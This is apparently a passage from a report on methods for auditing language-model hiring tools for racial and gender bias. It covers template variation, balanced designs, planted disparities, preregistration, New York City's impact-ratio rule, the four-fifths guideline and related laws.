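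A mixed model is a regression that jointly estimates the variation from wordings, names and applications. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes what this can add to an average. Models scored about 83% both on questions about tables and on questions about logical fallacies. On the tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Similarly, two hiring models could have the same average gap, but the gap could be stable across prompts in one model and change sign between prompts in the other.

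### One template against many on the same budget

*BiAxisBias*, published in May 2026, tested how much an audit gains from using many prompts. It gave eight models 200 statements expressing stereotypes, each in 401 templates, which produced 641,600 responses. The templates varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the person or institution said to hold the belief, the emotional tone and the wording.

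One experiment varied only the wording of a yes-or-no question. The five versions included "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

Some of those changes would have happened without rewording, so the researchers compared three wordings with three identical calls on a subset of 320 combinations. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical ones. The difference is about 4 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 7.5), but the interval includes zero when the calculation also allows for the choice of models and statements. Rewording probably had an effect in these eight models, but the result may not apply to others.

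Different wordings moved each model's overall score by 5 to 14 points, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Changing the task altered the ranking more. When the researchers presented the same statements in the style of four different bias tests, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once.

They then simulated audits of 200 responses per model, drawn from the responses they had already collected. One kind of audit put all 200 statements through a single template. Another drew 200 combinations of statement and template at random. A third spread the responses evenly over 18 conditions, such as a particular role or tone. They repeated each kind of audit 10,000 times and compared each score with the average over all 360 templates in the 18 conditions.

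| Audit of 200 responses per model | Average error (points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Spread evenly over 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Random sampling did nearly as well as the more elaborate design, so an auditor needs variety more than a careful plan for distributing it. The error fell roughly in line with the formula for *T* templates, from 10.63 points with one condition to 6.28 with four and 3.80 with nine. Dividing 10.63 by the square root of the number of conditions would give 5.3 and 3.5.

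*BiAxisBias* measured agreement with stereotypes, not hiring decisions, and a hiring audit would probably gain less from using several templates. A template that makes a model agree more often with everything raises its stereotype score. In a hiring audit, a template that makes the model accept more applicants from every group raises both acceptance rates but has little effect on the gap between them. The single-template audits also used only one task, role and tone, so their error of 10.63 points reflects much more than wording.

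### Checking that the audit can find a gap

#### Balanced assignment

The simplest way to give every group the same applications is to submit each application under every name, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their main test. If that takes too many prompts, each application should still appear equally often with each group. The next table shows a Latin square, an arrangement in which each group appears once with every application and once with every wording.

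| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application A | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| Application B | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
| Application C | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| Application D | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |

The square needs 16 prompts instead of 64, but it can't separate a gap that depends on the wording from one that depends on the application. Auditors should therefore keep qualification levels outside the square and repeat the whole square at each level.

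The auditor should then check the balance by comparing the average quality of the applications assigned to each group. The quality scores should come from a separate run in which every application appears under every name. This check would have revealed the faulty schedule in Vohra and Ravikiran's test of paraphrases.

#### Planted disparities

An audit that finds no gap may be unable to detect one. To check, the auditor adds a disparity of known size to a copy of the results, for example by changing 3% of one group's acceptances to rejections, and runs the full analysis on that copy. If the analysis doesn't recover the added disparity, its finding of no gap is weak evidence that none exists. The added disparity has to be about the size of the smallest gap that matters, because an analysis can recover large disparities and miss small ones, as Vohra and Ravikiran's did.

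An audit looking for reversals should also include a planted reversal, in which one group is ahead at one level and behind at another. An analysis that pools the levels would miss it.

Adding an artificial disparity to the results tests only the statistical analysis. To test the prompts as well, an auditor could instruct the model to slightly favor one group in a few runs, then check that the measured gap moves in that direction.

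#### Equivalence tests

In an equivalence test, the auditor fixes a margin, such as 2 percentage points, before seeing the data. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within 2 points of zero, the auditor can conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin.

Suppose an audit measures a gap of 0.5 points. With a standard error of 0.6, the 90% interval runs from −0.5 to +1.5, and the model passes. With a standard error of 1.5, it runs from −2.0 to +3.0, so the audit has neither found a gap nor ruled one out.

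A model should have to pass at every qualification level, since the pooled gap can be near zero even when the gaps at individual levels are large. Unless the employer uses a single fixed prompt, the standard error must also include the variation between wordings. Without it, enough trials on one template would produce a pass that applies only to that template.

### The cost of a larger design

Crossing levels, wordings, names and jobs multiplies the number of prompts. An audit with four qualification conditions, 16 wordings, ten jobs and 50 names in each of two groups needs 4 × 16 × 10 × 100 = 64,000 prompts. That is feasible, since An and colleagues used 756,000 for each of their three main models, nearly twelve times as many, with only five wordings of the request. Most of the extra work is in writing and checking the prompts.

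A pilot can show how many wordings are worth using. In Qiu's mathematics test, a pilot with 15 questions predicted that using ten templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. The measured factor on other questions was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 random splits of the questions, and single pilots were off by up to 16%.

Earlier results can replace a pilot study. Qiu used ten earlier AI systems' published results on a programming test to predict how much less precise a typical new system's score would be if the tasks came from only a few software projects. The prediction was within 3% for most designs. Individual systems varied a good deal, so an auditor should still recalculate the margin of error from the new data.

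### Keeping the prompts realistic

If a large set of templates includes many that no employer would use, the average over them describes a situation that never occurs. De la Cuesta and colleagues criticize their own field, political science, for the same problem. In 88% of the articles they reviewed, every characteristic of the hypothetical profiles was equally likely, which can produce combinations that hardly exist.

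Labels such as "somewhat qualified" are open to the same criticism, but an auditor can vary qualifications without them. Castleman and colleagues collected 186 real job adverts in 25 categories and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. They generated a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, then made stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications and weaker versions by removing required ones. They read 80 of the résumé pairs themselves and removed four with errors. The results were similar with adverts from other job sites and with real résumés.

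With this method, the auditor knows which of two résumés is better without relying on a recruiter's opinion. It also works with an employer's own adverts, and the same résumés could be used in an audit where the model accepts or rejects applicants one by one at each level.

### The freedom to choose among results

A design with many conditions produces many results, and an auditor could report only the convenient ones. In the worked example, each template had a 31% chance of showing the wrong sign. An auditor who tried ten templates would have a 97.5% chance of finding at least one with the wrong sign, and could publish only that one.

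The way fairness is measured can also change an audit's result. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) studied a system that predicts who has public health insurance. They varied whether the evaluation combined all minority groups, whether it left out small ones, and which part of the population it covered. These choices alone could give the same system vastly different fairness scores. They recommend calculating the score for every reasonable combination of choices and publishing all the results. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) similarly recommends reporting how many prompts an investigator tried and discarded.

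The stronger safeguard is preregistration, in which the auditor publishes the hypotheses, prompts and analysis before collecting data. It works well when the data do not exist yet, but an auditor of a language model can secretly run the experiment first and register whichever version gave the desired result.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the experiment and then running it on the next suitable model to be released. They tested this with 11 set-ups and 20 models on two tasks in which there was no real effect. One task was to judge whether people had eaten less on the second of two days. A set-up that produced a false effect in one model failed to do so in the next model 73% of the time in this task and 74% of the time in the other.

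Much of that may be chance. In the diet task, a result of 53 out of 100 counted as a false effect, and a model guessing at random would get at least that many in 31% of runs. A lucky result would therefore fail to recur 69% of the time by chance alone. Filtering out lucky results is still useful, and preregistration is partly meant to do that, but this suggests the protocol might protect less against a prompt that reliably pushes every model the same way.

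The proposal suits general claims, such as that stated qualifications reverse the racial gap. The wait for a suitable model would usually be short, since one appeared about every two weeks in the period that Thomas and colleagues studied. The proposal doesn't suit an employer that needs to audit the model it already uses. For that employer, an outside party could hold a large pool of wordings, names and résumés and draw the test set at random after the auditor has registered the plan. The auditor could then practise on other prompts, but not on those in the test set.

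The plan should also name one main test, such as a test of the interaction between race and qualification level, and treat all other tests as secondary. Hoffstedde and colleagues applied a stricter correction for multiple comparisons to their main tests than to their exploratory ones. Vohra and Ravikiran chose one main test in advance and reported their later additions separately.

### Reporting checklist

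An audit report should include:

- the estimand, meaning the decision, the applicants and the prompts to which the result applies, with the exact model version and the test dates
- the full text of every prompt, the list of names, and where both came from
- the numbers of qualification levels, wordings, names, applications and trials
- each group's acceptance rate and the gap at every level, in percentage points and log-odds
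- the interaction between group and level, with its confidence interval
- the weights behind any pooled gap, and the reason for choosing them
- the variation in the gap between wordings and between names, and whether the margins of error include it
- the check that all groups received applications of equal quality
- the smallest planted disparity the analysis could detect, and the margin for any claim that a gap is negligible
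- the registered plan, any departures from it, the number of prompts tried and discarded, and the treatment of invalid answers

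## What bias-audit rules measure and how the choice of test applicants changes the result

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to make companies commission and publish such audits for commercial products. Unlike a correspondence audit, the city's audit normally counts how often the software selected real applicants from each group, whatever their qualifications.

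### What New York City's law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, which must include a test for disparate impact. A hiring practice has a disparate impact when it leads to different outcomes for different groups, even if the employer applies it to everyone in the same way and intends no discrimination. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, sets out the detailed requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

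The law applies when an employer relies only on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that treats a language model's score as one of several equally weighted criteria does not need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and Gaebler and colleagues note that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months.

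If the software selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The table shows four of the 14 combined groups in the city's worked example.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
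|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The lowest ratio, for Native American women, is based on only 17 people. If the software had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but they must still publish its numbers and explain the omission.

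If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the whole sample's median. This rate can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 from one group and 5 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

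The cutoff can also affect which group has the highest selection rate. Gaebler and colleagues calculated impact ratios from GPT-3.5's ratings of the real teaching applicants. When only a rating of 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than White applicants. When the cutoff was 4, White applicants had the highest rate, and when it was 3, the rates were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise, so the reversal may be due to chance.

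#### Real applicants and test applicants

The audit must use historical data, meaning records of how the software assessed real people. Employers may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, which the rule does not define. They must then explain why they used test data and how they obtained it. A correspondence audit with invented applicants would count as test data, so an employer with enough historical data could not use one to meet the requirement.

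Using real applicants stops a supplier from inventing convenient ones, but someone must still choose whose applicants to include. An employer may rely on an audit that combines several employers' records if it contributes its own. Suppose the software selects 40% of one group and 30% of another among that employer's applicants, with 1,000 applicants in each group. The employer's impact ratio is 0.75. If other employers contribute 9,000 applicants in each group, with selection rates of 40% and 38%, the combined rates are 40% and 37.2%, and the published ratio is 0.93.

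Combining employers' records is particularly risky with a language model, because each employer may use a different prompt. If one employer's prompt favoured men and another's favoured women, the combined ratio could still be close to 1.

#### Qualifications and prompts

The rule does not require the auditor to compare applicants with similar qualifications. In the following invented example, the software accepts 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones, regardless of group.

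| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 60, of whom 48 accepted | 40, of whom 32 accepted |
| Weak applicants | 40, of whom 8 accepted | 60, of whom 12 accepted |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% |

Group B's impact ratio is 0.79, although a correspondence audit would find no gap. Conversely, if the software penalises a group's names but that group's applicants are better qualified, the selection rates may be equal.

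The city's ratio alone cannot show whether the software treats similar applicants differently. That does not make it the wrong measure, because disparate impact law also covers whether the criteria the software uses to rate applicants match what the job requires.

The rule also does not require employers to disclose the prompt or the model version. The published summary must give the audit date, the source and an explanation of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. Employers must tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the software assesses, but this information goes in a separate notice, and the calculation does not use it.

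While the rule was still a draft, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, raised the related objection that the law defined the impact ratio but not the procedures that would make an audit adequate (DCWP, *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*).

#### Enforcement

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and Gaebler and colleagues point out that it imposes no obligations on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. In one of the rule's examples, software that scores "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, and the example includes no further steps. Under this law, employers can be fined for failing to audit, publish or notify, but not for a low ratio.

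The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

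### The four-fifths guideline

The usual benchmark for an impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which were adopted by federal agencies in 1978. Enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, or a ratio below 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

The guideline is a rule of thumb with exceptions. A ratio above 0.8 can indicate adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not indicate it if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual. Courts also use tests of statistical significance, which can lead to the opposite conclusion. With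 enough applicants, a ratio of 0.95 can be highly significant, while a ratio of 0.6 among 20 applicants may be due to chance.

In an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged employers to take race into account. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, planned to rescind them. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reports that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

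Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the disparate impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that those provisions are among the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for biased hiring software. Burrows emphasizes asking whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, which an impact ratio cannot show.

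New York City's formula is in the city's own rule, so it does not depend on the federal guidelines. But the city takes its race and sex categories from a form that employers file with the federal government, and the EEOC (2026) has proposed to end that filing requirement. If the requirement ends, the city might have to define the categories itself.

### Impact ratios in the email experiment

The emails that An and colleagues generated show how much an impact ratio depends on the applicants in the test. Each ratio in the table is the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest, with the gap between them in percentage points in brackets. The ratios illustrate the arithmetic but are not legal findings, because the applicants were invented and no employer used the decisions.

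| Model | Unspecified | Highly qualified | Somewhat qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 0.97 (2.14) | 0.99 (0.78) | 0.81 (9.93) | 0.74 (0.08) |
| Llama2-7b | 0.87 (7.17) | 0.97 (2.46) | 0.94 (3.59) | 0.91 (0.99) |
| Llama2-13b | 0.84 (5.59) | 0.93 (4.32) | 0.84 (5.93) | 0.79 (0.68) |

The four-fifths guideline would flag Llama2-13b at "not qualified", because the lowest group's acceptance rate is less than 0.8 times the highest group's. It would not flag the model at "somewhat qualified", where the ratio stays above 0.8, even though the gap between the two rates is larger (5.93 points, compared with 0.68). With 10,000 applicants in each group, the lowest group would receive 593 fewer acceptances than the highest at "somewhat qualified" and 68 fewer at "not qualified".

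The contrast is even greater in Mistral, where a gap of 0.08 points gives a ratio of 0.74 and a gap of 9.93 points gives 0.81. But Mistral accepted so few applicants described as "not qualified" that the differences between groups could easily be due to chance, and the guideline's exception for small numbers would probably apply. That exception is harder to invoke for Llama2-13b, because among "not qualified" applicants, the groups it accepted most and least often both differed significantly from the average.

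A ratio has this property because it measures a gap relative to the highest acceptance rate. The next table shows the effect of a model lowering one group's log-odds of acceptance by 0.5, regardless of qualifications.

| Applicants in the test | Favoured group accepted | Other group accepted | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 92.0% | 3.0 | 0.97 |
| Borderline | 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 | 0.76 |
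| Weak | 5% | 3.1% | 1.9 | 0.62 |

The model has the same bias in all three rows, but an auditor who tested only strong applicants would report a ratio well above 0.8. If the favoured group's acceptance rate is 95%, the other group's would have to fall below 76% to fail the guideline. A ratio of rejection rates would instead move further from 1 as applicants get stronger. Among the strong applicants here, the model rejects the disadvantaged group 1.6 times as often as the favoured one.

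An impact ratio pooled across prompt conditions can also hide a reversal between groups. When prompts to Llama2-13b leave qualifications unspecified, Black women have the highest acceptance rate, so their ratio is 1, and White men's is 0.88. When the prompts describe applicants as "somewhat qualified", White men's ratio rises to almost 1 and Black women's falls to 0.89. Pooling all four conditions gives both groups a ratio of 0.97. A summary in the form that New York City requires would show the pooled ratios but not the reversal.

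### Other laws and the Workday case

The European Union's AI Act calls for different evidence. According to Gao and colleagues, it classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring. A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements, which include examining its data for possible bias and keeping technical documentation. Relevant evidence would include how a developer built and tested the system for its intended use, and a single impact ratio would be a small part of that evidence. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

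California's Civil Rights Council issued regulations, effective October 2025, that apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. The regulations make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defense, along with the quality, scope and recency of the testing and what the employer did about the results. They do not prescribe a particular test. An employer that tested only highly qualified applicants could present the results in court, but an opponent could challenge the scope of the test.

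Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers and employers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also required employers to have a risk-management programme and complete regular impact assessments describing a system's purpose, data, performance and known risks. These assessments could include results for several prompts and applicant pools. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start to June 2026 so that they had time to revise it.

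Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which supplies screening software, must face class-action claims from job applicants. The applicants allege that Workday's algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

In a case like this, the most direct evidence is how the software treated the people who applied and whether its criteria were relevant to the jobs. A correspondence audit of the same software could help show whether names or other cues caused a difference. Testing a general-purpose language model with a researcher's own prompt would provide much weaker evidence, because the product may use another model, other instructions or additional rules.

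### What one audit result can prove

A well-run correspondence audit with one template can show that changing the identity cue changed the decisions in that configuration, which includes the model version, prompt, job, applicants and names. A clear gap in decisions refutes the claim that the system never responds to such cues. If an employer uses exactly that configuration, the gap is also direct evidence about the employer's decisions.

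The same result cannot show that the model favours one group among all applicants. For example, Llama2-13b favoured Black women over White men when the prompt did not state qualifications, but favoured White men over Black women when it described applicants as "somewhat qualified".

Even a precise finding of no gap cannot establish that the model is fair, because another template or a pool with more borderline applicants might reveal a gap.

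Even an audit with many templates would miss discrimination that does not depend on the cues it changes. A model that is given no names will show no name gap, but it may still disadvantage a group through details such as an applicant's word choice or career history. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from the teaching applications, models could still infer race and gender with considerable accuracy, and the impact ratios hardly changed. The researchers therefore regard a correspondence audit as a conservative measure of disparate impact.

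New York City's method counts final outcomes, so it covers those indirect routes, but it cannot separate them from real differences in qualifications. An employer needs both kinds of audit to learn whether outcomes differ and whether identity cues are the reason. If the impact ratio is low and the correspondence audit shows no gap at any qualification level, the next step is to check whether the software's criteria are necessary for the job.

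### The case for a simple standard test

A single standard test, with the same prompt and applicants for every supplier, lets buyers compare products and lets a regulator see whether a product has changed since last year. Small employers can afford it, and auditors have fewer results from which to pick a favourable one.

Some evidence suggests that one prompt template can be enough. When Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt in four ways, the measured gaps varied only slightly more than sampling error would explain, so more paraphrases would have added little. But they tested this only on GPT-3.5 with one pool of applicants.

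The main objection is that a supplier may be able to choose the template or the applicants. A supplier that knows its model shows a gap only for borderline candidates can submit an audit of excellent ones without falsifying anything. In the email data, all three models have impact ratios of at least 0.93 at "highly qualified", so each would look acceptable under the four-fifths guideline if the audit used only that label.

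A regulator could remove that choice by setting the test, but a supplier could then tune its product to the published prompt. The product might treat everyone equally on the test but not with an employer's own instructions. New York City's reliance on historical data gives some protection because the records come from actual use, but employers can still dilute a poor result by combining their data with other employers' data.

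The case for a standard test is stronger than the case for a single template. Results are comparable if every supplier takes the same test, whether it contains one template and one level of qualification or 40 templates and several levels. A regulator could write one set of prompts for the whole industry, keep most of them private and replace them regularly. Small employers could use the published results for the product they buy, but they would still need to test any instructions they add.
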